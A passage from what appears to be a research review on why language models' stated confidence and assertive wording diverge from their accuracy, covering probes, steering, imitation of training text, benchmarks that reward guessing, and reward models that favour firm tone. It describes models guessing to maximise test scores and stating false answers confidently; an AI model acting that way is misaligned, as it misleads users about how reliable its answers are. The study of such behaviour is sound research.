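Probes of internal activity are often better calibrated than models' stated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that in reasoning models answering factual questions, a probe applied just before the final answer was far better calibrated than the model's own rating. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar advantage. However, researchers fit a probe to graded answers, so it learns how often the model is right and can be well calibrated without being good at identifying errors.

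Activations help less in predicting whether an answer is correct when other signals are also available. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to signals taken from the output raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions, and by less than 0.005 on another task where the other signals were already near the maximum. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a gain of at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt alone. It argues that activations must encode a refusal because refusing is the model's own decision, but that the model need not represent whether its answer is correct, since that depends on the world.

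Probes partly detect how difficult a question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, across different questions, activations early in the reasoning added little information about correctness beyond what difficulty provided. The activations could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty cannot explain.

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong intermediate results in arithmetic problems and trained probes to detect them. The probes detected the planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 but were close to chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong. Probes trained to predict wrong final answers might do better.

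An internal signal of uncertainty does not by itself make a model hedge. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) followed a small classical Chinese language model through its training, which included no later stage to shape its behavior. As training went on, the internal signal grew stronger, but the model's text never expressed uncertainty.

### What a confidence rating predicts

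Kumaran's *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* examines what a model's rating of its own answer measures, using a method adapted from animal research. In the animal version, a rat makes a choice and then either waits for a reward or gives up and starts again.

A model first answered a question. In a separate request, it was given its answer and had to rate its confidence in that answer, either on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or from 0 to 100. Later it was given the question and answer again and had to either send the answer to an imaginary user or abstain. Neither of the earlier requests mentioned this choice. Kumaran also recorded the probability the model had assigned to its chosen option, adjusted for overconfidence measured on separate questions.

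Four models answered questions from MMLU-Pro and a four-option version of SimpleQA without step-by-step reasoning. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for labeled ratings. The table gives the SimpleQA results for both outcomes.

| Model | Ratings, right or wrong | Ratings, commit or abstain | Token probability, right or wrong | Token probability, commit or abstain |
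|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Across both question sets, labeled ratings predicted the later decision better than they predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13. For token probabilities, the median difference was only 0.02. In GPT-4o, however, token probabilities predicted both the decision and correctness better than labeled ratings did.

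Ratings also predicted commitment better than correctness in 15 of 16 comparisons with reasoning models, by a median of 0.16. Token probabilities were a poorer benchmark for these models because a reasoning model has often settled on an answer before it writes the final token. In four of seven comparisons, the models' ratings predicted correctness better than token probabilities did.

### Removing what ratings share with token probabilities

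The gap between the two outcomes is weak evidence on its own. If a model abstains whenever it has rated its answer below 60 percent, its ratings predict its decisions perfectly, even if they reflect nothing but imperfect evidence about whether the answer is correct.

To rule this out, Kumaran used linear regression to predict each rating from the token probability, then kept the part that the prediction missed:

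$$\text{remainder} = \text{rating} - (a + b \times \text{token probability})$$

After the token probabilities' share was removed, the labeled ratings still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Removing the ratings' share from the token probabilities left a signal that predicted both abstention (0.63) and correctness (0.69). Kumaran argues that what remained of the ratings would have predicted neither outcome if ratings were just a noisy version of the evidence in the token probabilities, and concludes that ratings partly reflect a readiness to commit that is separate from evidence about the truth.

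That conclusion depends on where the noise arises. If a model misjudges a false answer as sound, that error can both raise its rating and lead it to commit to the answer. The remainder would then predict the decision but not correctness, as Kumaran found, even though the rating and the decision were both attempts to estimate the truth. The test shows that ratings and decisions share something that token probabilities lack and that does not track correctness, but it does not distinguish a readiness to commit from a shared error. In either case, the rating misleads anyone who reads it as the probability that the answer is right.

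Kumaran finds further support in cases where the remainder scored below 0.5 for correctness, meaning that higher values tended to go with wrong answers. Much of this reversal is probably a side effect of the arithmetic, because when ratings barely vary, subtracting the predicted part leaves little except the token probability with its sign reversed. Gemma 4 rated more than 98 percent of its MMLU-Pro answers at 100. Its token probabilities scored 0.80 for correctness, and the remainder of its numerical ratings scored 0.22, close to the 0.20 that the token probabilities would score with their sign reversed. The same side effect lowers the remainder's score for abstention, so it can't explain why that score was above chance.

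The remainder's effect varied widely. After the subtraction, the AUROC for abstention on SimpleQA fell from 0.80 to 0.77 for Gemma 4's labeled ratings and from 0.71 to 0.54 for GPT-4o's.

### Activity just after the answer

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's activations recorded right after it answered, before any mention of abstaining. One probe predicted, with an AUROC of 0.94, whether the model would later abstain. Another predicted the answer's correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66, about the same as the model's labeled ratings and token probabilities combined. The activations therefore contained more information about errors than the ratings did, but hardly any that the token probabilities lacked.

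Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, had already traced confidence ratings to the same position, mainly in Gemma 3. Replacing the activations there with those from a question the model had rated differently moved the new rating towards that question's rating. Token probabilities explained 10 percent of the variation in ratings, while activations at this position explained 38 percent. The answers were only a few tokens long, and a check found no hedges in them. A signal that forms after an answer comes too late to put "I think" in front of it, although a following sentence could still express the doubt.

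Kumaran used steering to test whether this activity can affect the decision to commit. He subtracted Gemma 4's average activations for its 100 lowest-rated answers from those for its 100 highest-rated ones, removed the part shared with a similar direction for token probability, and added the result to the model's activations at the point where it chose whether to commit. Across 200 other questions, steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model seldom abstained anyway.

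The probes and correlations show only that ratings and decisions vary together. Steering shows that a change along a direction specific to ratings can change the decision. It does not show that Gemma 4 normally uses this direction, because steering can put a model in a state that rarely occurs or affect the decision through a different mechanism. Steering along the part specific to token probability also changed how often the model abstained, so the decision is not linked to ratings alone.

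Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, make a stronger claim about separation, based on three families of small open models. They found that the direction for accuracy and the direction for stated confidence were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. (A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, and 0 that they are at right angles.) They infer that models encode their likely accuracy but fail to use it when stating their confidence. The near-zero cosine is weak support for this, because unrelated directions are usually almost at right angles in a space with so many dimensions. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so the typical cosine between two random directions is about

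$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{4096}} \approx 0.016$$

Another result is harder to attribute to chance. Comparing a model's average activations at high and low confidence gave one direction, and comparing them at high and low accuracy gave another. The two directions partly agreed when the model only rated its chance of answering correctly, with a cosine of up to 0.26, but opposed each other when it gave its answer and rating in the same reply, with a cosine as low as −0.63.

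### A direction for doubtful wording

The experiments on commitment used ratings and one-letter decisions, mostly on multiple-choice questions, so they do not show how a model comes to word a sentence firmly. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, studied the wording of short answers, using a language model to judge how doubtful each one sounded.

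Researchers prompted three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to express uncertainty, then recorded their activations at the end of each question. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for questions that drew firm answers from the average for questions that drew doubtful ones, which gave a direction. Adding this direction to a model's activations made its answers sound more doubtful, and subtracting it made them sound firmer. A direction computed from TriviaQA questions also worked on NQ-Open and PopQA.

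Ji and colleagues conclude that a single direction in a model's internal activity governs verbal uncertainty. Their steering results show that one direction is enough to change the wording. But they found that direction by subtracting one average from another, which always yields one direction, so they could not have found a second this way.

The researchers then compared how certain the wording sounded with semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. False answers were common when semantic entropy was high but the wording sounded certain. A simple statistical model that used both signals predicted false answers better than semantic entropy alone. The table gives the average AUROC over the three models and the average share of questions they refused to answer.

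| Question set | Semantic entropy | Wording | Both | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 4% |
| NQ-Open | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 8% |
| PopQA | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 32% |

The improvement was largest where refusals were most common. Ji and colleagues counted refusals as not false, and refusals sound highly uncertain, so part of the gain probably came from recognizing them. The small gain on TriviaQA better indicates how much wording adds when a model nearly always answers.

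They also used the direction to correct the tone of answers that their detector flagged. The strength of the push depended on how far semantic entropy exceeded the doubt in the wording, with both on a common scale:

$$\alpha = \text{semantic uncertainty} - \text{verbal uncertainty}$$

The push was zero when the difference was negative and capped when the difference was large. For Llama 3.1 8B, confidently worded false answers fell from 32.4 to 22.3 percent of all questions, averaged over the three sets. Refusals rose from 19.1 to 27.9 percent, and correct answers fell from 48.5 to 46.4 percent. False answers of any tone fell to 25.7 percent, so about two-thirds of that first drop came from giving fewer false answers and the rest from wording them more doubtfully.

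Pushing the flagged answers in random directions also lowered the average share of confident false answers, to 28.0 percent. On TriviaQA, random directions achieved about three-quarters of the chosen direction's reduction. The chosen direction had a clearly larger effect than random ones on the other two datasets, but some of its benefit came from disturbing the model when it was likely to be wrong.

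### Emotional and logical assertiveness

An assertive tone may have more than one internal component. Tsujimura and Tagade (*LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, 2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 to predict human ratings of assertiveness for 645 texts. The model's activations for the highly assertive texts formed two clusters, which they labeled "emotional" and "logical" with the help of summaries by ChatGPT. They had expected the activations to distinguish certainty from persuasion.

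Removing the emotional direction made the model's predictions worse for many kinds of text, including all the less assertive ones. Removing the logical direction mainly affected its predictions for assertive texts in the logical cluster. Expressions of certainty partly overlapped with that cluster but had little effect on the predictions.

Only 25 of the texts counted as highly assertive, so the two clusters might not appear in a larger sample. The experiment also tested how a model rates the tone of existing texts, not how it chooses a tone for its own answers. It measured error as the difference between the model's ratings and human ratings of assertiveness, so it doesn't show whether either kind of assertiveness accompanies false claims.

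## Why training separates tone from knowledge

A model's probabilities and the consistency of its repeated answers usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than its wording does. Researchers have proposed several explanations. Models learn phrasing from authors who knew their subject, developers grade models on tests that reward guessing, and human raters tend to mark down answers that sound doubtful. Models may also have only a limited ability to recognize their own errors, which changing their tone could not fix. These explanations are compatible, but they account for different parts of the mismatch.

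### Imitating authors who knew the answer

People seldom write about the capital of Vanuatu unless they know what it is. A base model trained to predict such text learns to state capitals plainly, whether or not it has learned the one in question. Yona, Geva and Matias similarly say that base models rarely express doubt because they learn from "authoritative internet text".

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 web pages that give the birthdays of little-known people, and 20 of the pages hedge the date. The model predicts such pages best if it hedges about 2 percent of the time. When someone asks for the birthday of a person it has never read about, it may spread its probability over all 365 dates, yet its chance of hedging can stay near 2 percent. The hedges in training reflected the writers' doubts, and the writers could not know what the model would retain.

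Tone and accuracy could still be weakly linked. Writers are probably less sure of obscure facts, which a model is also least likely to have learned, so a model that copies their hedges would sometimes hedge answers that are likely to be wrong.

In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) looked for such phrases in posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The posts came from the Pile, a popular collection of training text. The table gives uses per million words.

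| Kind of phrase | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| Certain, such as "I'm sure" | 280 | 104 |
| Doubtful, such as "It could be" | 222 | 436 |

People answering questions used the doubtful phrases about four times as often as the certain ones. A model that copied them closely would use more hedges than boosters, so imitation is a poor explanation for boosters. Imitation better explains plain statements, because the doubtful phrases appeared only about once in every 2,300 words of answers, and most answers probably contained none. The count covers only a few phrases on one group of sites, and other training text could differ.

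Many phrases about certainty did not express a degree of belief. People asking questions often wrote "I'm sure" to admit ignorance, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error", and people answering often wrote "I think" to be polite. In a sample of 100 uses of "100%", three expressed complete certainty, while 44 were negated, as in "I'm not 100% sure". Such text gives a model little basis for associating confident wording with knowledge.

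The same study found signs of this in how models responded to inserted phrases. The base version of GPT-3 answered correctly 47 percent of the time when a trivia prompt ended with a hedge, compared with 40 percent when it ended with an expression of certainty. Much of the difference came from phrases such as "We realize it's". Because the researchers chose the phrases, the experiment does not show how a model picks its own wording.

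### Copying the style of training examples

Instruction tuning gives a model more text to imitate, and its effect is easier to test. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on trivia questions in three ways. To measure how unfamiliar a question was, they sampled 12 answers to it from the base model and counted the wrong ones.

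| Answers in the training examples | Behavior on less familiar questions |
|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | More wrong answers |
| The true answer to familiar questions, "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones | More replies of "I don't know" |
| As many "I don't know" answers, but unrelated to familiarity | No change in the mix of replies |

Kang and colleagues argue that when a model trains on a question it has no knowledge of, it struggles to learn the answer but can still reduce its training error by learning what kind of response such questions receive. It then gives that kind of response to any unfamiliar question. When they trained a model on exam questions where the correct option for every unfamiliar example was B or C, it drifted towards B and C on unfamiliar test questions.

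If the people who write training examples look up each answer and state it plainly, a model should learn to answer plainly even when it knows nothing about the question. The experiment does not quite show this, because it used a single small model and compared giving an answer with saying "I don't know", rather than comparing firm answers with hedged ones. It does show that a model can learn to connect its response to its own lack of knowledge if the examples make that connection. Ordinary training examples don't, because the people who write them don't know what a particular model knows. Yona, Geva and Matias point out that training a model to say "I don't know" about a fact it does know teaches it to express doubt it doesn't have.

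### Why base models guess

Imitation accounts for the plain wording, but a model that knew every fact would have no false answers to word plainly. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model must make some errors even if its training text contains none. Their proof turns the model into a classifier, which labels a text valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability and an error otherwise. They imagine testing this classifier on an even mix of valid texts and random errors, and show that

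$$\text{error rate} \ge 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is tiny. The inequality means that if a model cannot tell valid statements of some kind from false ones, it cannot reliably produce valid ones.

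Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only one by one. For such facts, the proof gives a minimum error rate close to the "singleton rate", the share of training examples whose question is answered only once in the training data. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen. The minimum falls further below the singleton rate when there are fewer training examples. At a 20 percent singleton rate, the paper's formula gives a minimum of about 8 percent for a million examples and about 19 percent for a billion.

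The proof is also consistent with the imitation argument. It assumes that the training text contains some "I don't know" replies, and that their rate can vary by question but doesn't depend on what the model will learn. A well-calibrated base model can match that rate and still guess whenever it answers.

However, the minimum applies only to calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues note that a developer could easily build a system that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know". This system would be badly calibrated as a model of text, but it would make no errors. Later training could move a model in that direction, so something else must explain why finished products still guess.

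### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues find that explanation in the way developers grade models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. If an error costs *k* points, answering pays only when

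$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{k}{k+1}$$

| Points lost for an error | Answering pays when confidence is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |

The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75 percent threshold, but its formula gives 3. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies the four-point penalty to question-answering products, on the view that a workplace assistant should answer only when it is at least 80 percent confident.

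Suppose two models can each reliably answer 600 of 1,000 questions, and each correct answer earns one point. One model declines to answer the rest and scores 600. The other guesses, gets 40 more right, and scores 640, so it ranks higher despite its 360 false answers. If each false answer lost three points, the model that guessed would score −440 and the other would still score 600.

Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten well-known tests, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide could rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contained false claims. They propose that mainstream tests state the penalty for wrong answers in their instructions, so that it is clear how confident a model must be to answer.

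Rewards of this kind change a model's behavior when researchers use them in training. Kang and colleagues gave a model two points for a right answer and took away three for a wrong one. The model guessed at unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost three points. With no penalty for abstaining, answering was worthwhile only above 60 percent confidence, and the model increasingly abstained. Public tests affect training less directly, by influencing which methods and models developers keep. Kalai and colleagues argue for this influence but don't measure it.

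The grading argument explains why models guess, but not by itself why the guesses sound firm. A grader that checks only for the right name gives one point to both "Port Vila" and "I think it's Port Vila, but I'm not sure", so the test creates no pressure to leave out the hedge. Firm wording scores higher only if the grader withholds credit from hedged answers. Kalai and colleagues write that right-or-wrong tests give no credit to answers that express uncertainty, but their formal result concerns abstentions, and they leave other ways of signaling doubt for later work. Their remedy has the same limitation, because a penalty that fell equally on hedged and unhedged errors would reduce guessing without creating any pressure to reword the remaining guesses.

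Sadi and colleagues found that their models guessed at incomplete questions without saying they were guessing. They describe this as the pattern that accuracy-only testing is predicted to produce. However, they caution that their study shows how the models behave but not why. The same guesses would be expected if the models had learned to imitate plainly worded answers.

### Raters and reward models

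Preference training acts on tone more directly, since raters see an answer's hedges. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues compared models before and after this stage. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base and instruction-tuned versions used more hedges than boosters, while the version with RLHF used more boosters. The chat versions of LLaMA-2 differed from the base versions in the same way. The base models' greater use of hedges fits the Stack Exchange counts, so the later shift to boosters probably came from further training. These results don't show whether either kind of phrase became a better or worse guide to accuracy.

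The researchers then tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project with 183 question-and-answer pairs about capital cities. Plain statements got an average score of 4.03, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Reward models usually learn to predict raters' choices through the formula

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

where R is a response's score. For two responses with the average scores, the formula predicts that raters would choose the plain statement over the hedged one 99.7 percent of the time, and over the boosted one 96 percent of the time.

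The preference is much weaker in the data used to train the reward model. In four collections of paired responses, hedges appeared in 4.47 percent of the preferred texts and 5.02 percent of the rejected ones, while boosters appeared in 2.72 and 2.95 percent. Raters chose hedged texts 9 percent less often than plain ones and 8 percent less often than boosted ones, and they also chose plain texts over boosted ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than for certainty. In their figures, raters treat hedges and boosters only slightly differently, and plain statements do best in both the raters' choices and the reward model's scores.

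"Bias" may also be too strong a word for the raters' choices. The paired texts differed in content as well as tone, and if hedged texts were more often vague or wrong, raters had good reason to reject them. The reward model's much larger penalty suggests that it exaggerated a mild tendency in the data, although that penalty was measured on short answers about capitals, which are not typical of the texts it learned from.

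In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models write product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides. To vary the tone, they gave the models hidden instructions to be authoritative or to be cautious and uncertain, or gave no such instruction. Paid crowdworkers, who were told they could look facts up, marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

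| Hidden instruction | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the opposite order to the researchers. They marked errors in authoritative text at about a tenth of the researchers' rate, and in cautious text at more than half of it. A reward model trained on such judgments would favor assertive answers even if the raters tried to reward accuracy.

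The researchers' own rates are less certain. They checked 300 outputs, about 60 for each of five kinds of instruction, so the difference between 12.5 and 24.6 percent could be due to chance. The cautious texts also tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be false. Neither problem explains why crowdworkers missed so many errors in the authoritative texts.

A separate group of raters scored each output's overall quality. These scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness ratings, though good answers may simply sound more assertive. In an earlier part of the study, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other fault, and factual errors lowered it much less. Preference training can therefore discourage abstention as well as hedging, which adds to the pressure from tests.

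Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which had gone through RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of quality. They call this preliminary evidence, since the two models differed in other ways. A general label such as "assertive" can also describe a model poorly. In one example from the paper, Llama 2 was asked how to make sloe gin and first warned that doing so might be illegal or harmful. A model can learn this kind of caution about safety without becoming more open about doubtful facts.

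### Reward models and confidence ratings

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models the same answer twice, once with a high confidence rating (7 to 10) added at the end and once with a low one (0 to 3). The models consistently scored the version with the high rating higher, whether the answer was good or bad. When the researchers attached a high rating to the worse of two answers and a low rating to the better one, the models chose the worse answer much more often than before.

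This is the clearest evidence that a reward model can favor expressed confidence for its own sake. But it concerns numerical confidence ratings, which Leng and colleagues note are rare in the data used to train reward models. The preference for high ratings is therefore probably a side effect of learning from other text, and a reward model could treat "I think" quite differently.

The paper also compares models before and after preference training. On a set of common-sense questions, the trained models gave mostly high confidence ratings, while the earlier versions used more of the scale. The paper reports that ordinary preference training made calibration worse, but its results are mixed. For Llama 3 8B, calibration error fell after this training in nine of twelve comparisons.

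Much of this improvement came from more accurate answers. On a set of school mathematics problems with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 55 to 74 percent and calibration error fell from 44 to 26 percentage points. If the ratings were too high throughout, these figures imply that the average rating barely changed, from about 98.5 percent before training to 99.6 percent after it. Even after training, the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52.

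### How well a model can recognize its errors

Yona, Geva and Matias argue that readers would still see many confident errors even if developers removed all these pressures and a model's tone matched its internal confidence exactly. Their reason is that the available confidence signals separate right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. In the studies they review, the AUROC for realistic factual questions is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy, one such signal, averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task.

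In one simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 got 25 percent of its answers wrong. To cut its errors to 5 percent by declining the least certain questions, the model had to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28 percent.

These figures make sense if the 5 percent refers to all questions, including those the model declines. A simple check assumes that confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. Reducing errors from 250 to 50 per 1,000 questions means removing 80 percent of them, and the share of right answers that the model loses is then

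$$\text{share lost} = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.8) - \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 52 percent for an AUROC of 0.71 and 27 percent for 0.85, very close to the published values.

| AUROC | Right answers given, per 1,000 questions | Wrong answers given | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions declined | 750 | 250 | 25% |
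| 0.71 | 360 | 50 | 12% |
| 0.85 | 540 | 50 | 8% |

On this reading, about one in eight of the more cautious model's answers would still be wrong at the lower AUROC. Reducing errors to 5 percent of the answers given would mean withholding even more right answers.

Hedging has the same limit. If the model hedged answers instead of declining them, it would have to hedge more than half of its right answers to mark 80 percent of its errors. Yona, Geva and Matias consider this tradeoff acceptable because a hedged answer, unlike a refusal, still gives the reader information.

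Yona, Geva and Matias describe the limit as a conjecture. The reviewed scores show what current methods achieve. They acknowledge that better methods might extract more information from a model's activations, but they doubt that models represent the truth of every obscure fact. They point out that probes for truthfulness often fail on new kinds of questions. They also note that researchers who trained models to report deliberate violations could not get them to report factual errors in the same way.

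### Which explanation covers which part

When a model's wording tracks accuracy less well than other signals the model already has, limited self-knowledge cannot explain the difference. In Tao and colleagues' test on SimpleQA, GPT-5's wording did no better than chance, while its ratings had an AUROC of 0.72, so at least that part of the gap comes from how it learned to write. Limited self-knowledge could account for at most the rest of the gap, from 0.72 to a perfect score, and perhaps less, since another signal might do better than the ratings.

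Imitation best explains the plain wording of most answers. It also explains why a model's wording only weakly tracks its uncertainty, since the training text expresses the writers' doubts, not the model's. The small classical Chinese model had a growing internal signal of uncertainty that never appeared in its wording. It had no later stage of training, so tone can separate from knowledge without preference training or any reward for guessing.

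Preference training probably makes the separation worse. It can explain the shift from hedges to boosters, and it creates an incentive to drop the hedges models learned from text. In the *MetaFaith* tests, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B was one of only two models that clearly sounded less certain on question sets where their answers were less consistent. This suggests that later training can weaken the link between tone and consistency. Instruction-tuned models also tend to give higher confidence ratings than base models. Kumaran's finding that these ratings predict commitment to an answer better than they predict its correctness would fit training that rewards standing by an answer, but it doesn't show which stage of training is responsible.

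Grading mainly affects how many doubtful answers a model gives, because it encourages the model to guess when it could decline to answer. It affects tone only when graders or reward models also penalize hedging. It can still have a large effect on readers, because the model states each extra guess in its usual tone.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

Most of the evidence compares finished models that differ in several ways. A stronger test would start from one model, change one part of its training at a time, and measure how often it answered and how well its tone matched its internal confidence.

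| Change to training | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|
| Imitation: place hedges in the examples where this model is uncertain | Tone follows internal confidence more closely |
| Grading: give credit for abstaining but ignore hedges | Fewer guesses, with the remaining ones worded as firmly as before |
| Preference: let hedged and plain versions of the same answer win equally often | More hedges, with little change in the number of guesses |

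The imitation test would need a comparison model trained on examples with as many hedges, but in random places, like the third model trained by Kang and colleagues. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a general increase in hedging for a better match between tone and accuracy. In the preference test, the model might hedge more without hedging on the doubtful answers, because removing a penalty on hedges does not teach a model where they belong.

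Researchers can run an easier test by changing the prompt instead of the training. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tells a model how many points it will lose for an error, varies only that number, and asks the model either to answer with a confidence rating or to abstain. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) recommends this kind of comparison because a change in accuracy could otherwise reflect a change in either ability or willingness to answer.

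Such a test would be more useful here if it also scored the tone of the answers the model still gives. If a higher penalty made a model abstain more often but left its other answers just as firm, that would support treating guessing and tone as separate problems. This result would not show how the model acquired its usual tone, because a model can follow a scoring rule in its instructions even if the rule played no part in its training.

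## Experiments that try to make tone follow accuracy

Researchers have tried to close the gap between tone and accuracy by changing language models' training, prompts and output, and most report better calibration. That alone is weak evidence that the gap isn't built into the models, because a model can become better calibrated by hedging more on every answer. Its tone becomes more informative only if it hedges mainly on its wrong answers.

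### Predicting errors, then changing the tone

The earliest of these fixes used a second model to predict a chatbot's mistakes. Mielke and colleagues had BlenderBot answer 50,000 trivia questions and marked each reply correct if it contained an accepted answer. They then trained a small network to predict from BlenderBot's activations whether a reply would be marked correct. They also fine-tuned BlenderBot to rewrite a reply in a requested tone while keeping its content. The system requested a confident tone if the predicted chance of being correct was above 37.5 percent, and a doubtful tone otherwise.

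BlenderBot's errors were partly predictable. The predicted probabilities had a calibration error of about 2 percentage points, although a low error was fairly easy to achieve because nearly all the answers were wrong. A predictor that used only the question did almost as well, so the network had probably learned which kinds of question BlenderBot got wrong. Human judges agreed that at least 96 percent of the rewrites had the requested tone, whether firm or doubtful.

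Accuracy among confident answers rose from 13.7 to 38.9 percent. Counts for the 3,793 test questions, calculated from the published percentages, show what happened to the other replies.

| | Original chatbot | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answers | 1,062 | 72 |
| Right answers among them | about 145 | about 28 |
| All other replies | 2,731 | 3,721 |
| Right answers among them | about 37 | about 165 |

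The pipeline cut confident wrong answers by 95 percent and confident right answers by 81 percent. Random hedging would have cut both equally and left accuracy among confident answers at 13.7 percent, so the pipeline hedged errors at a higher rate and made the remaining confident answers more trustworthy. But it also hedged most of the right answers that had been confident, and tone as a whole became a worse guide to which answers were right. If tone counts only as confident or not, the AUROC dropped from about 0.77 to 0.57.

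This happened largely because Mielke and colleagues chose the cutoff that gave the highest accuracy among confident answers, which favors a system that rarely sounds confident. A lower cutoff would have left more answers sounding confident, both right and wrong.

They also tested a version that requested a doubtful tone for every question. Only about 27 of its replies still sounded confident, and six of those (22.2 percent) were right. Some of the improvement may therefore have required no error prediction. The paper reports that the full pipeline did significantly better than this version, but an ordinary comparison of the pipeline's 28 out of 72 with this version's six out of 27 would not rule out chance.

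Changing the tone sometimes changed the content too. When asked what kind of animal a frogmouth is, the original chatbot said it was "a type of amphisbaenia" (a legless reptile). The new version replied, "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of freshwater fish." A frogmouth is a bird, so the new answer was still wrong, but it included a warning that it might be.

### Rewriting answers with phrases from a list

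Yeh and colleagues developed a similar method, retrieval-augmented linguistic calibration. It starts with an estimate μ of the confidence behind an answer, based on the answer's wording, its token probabilities or the agreement among 20 sampled answers. It then adjusts the estimate:

$$\mu' = \sigma\bigl(w \cdot \text{logit}(\mu) + b\bigr), \qquad \text{logit}(\mu) = \ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

Here σ is the inverse of the logit, and the researchers fit the numbers *w* and *b* to graded answers from the first 30 percent of each question set. The system looks up the five hedging phrases whose usual meaning is closest to the adjusted confidence, and another model uses them to rewrite the answer.

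If *w* is positive, the formula can lower the estimates or squeeze them together, but it can't change their order. So when the estimate comes from the answer's own wording, the rewritten answers should separate right from wrong no better than the originals did. Calibration error still fell by about 40 percent (first row of the table). The figures are averages over five models, on questions the researchers had not used for fitting.

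| Source of the confidence estimate | MMLU | SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer's wording | 38% | 43% | 40% |
| Token probabilities | 47% | 51% | 42% |
| Agreement among answers | 50% | 59% | 45% |

Agreement among answers contains information that the wording lacks, and using it produced the largest reductions. But the models had sounded too confident overall, and the first row suggests that most of the improvement came from making them sound less confident in general, which required no new information about which answers were wrong.

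A formula fitted to TruthfulQA reduced calibration error on MMLU by 62 percent, compared with 50 percent for a formula fitted to MMLU itself. Yeh and colleagues explain that fitting to a question set with a stronger and more consistent bias produces a formula that corrects more strongly.

When the rewriting model received the target confidence without the list of suggested phrases, the tone of its answers followed the target less closely. The same three small models rated the phrases in the list and judged the tone of the rewritten answers, so people who read the phrases differently might notice less improvement, though Yeh and colleagues checked these judges against human ratings.

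### Hedges from a separate model

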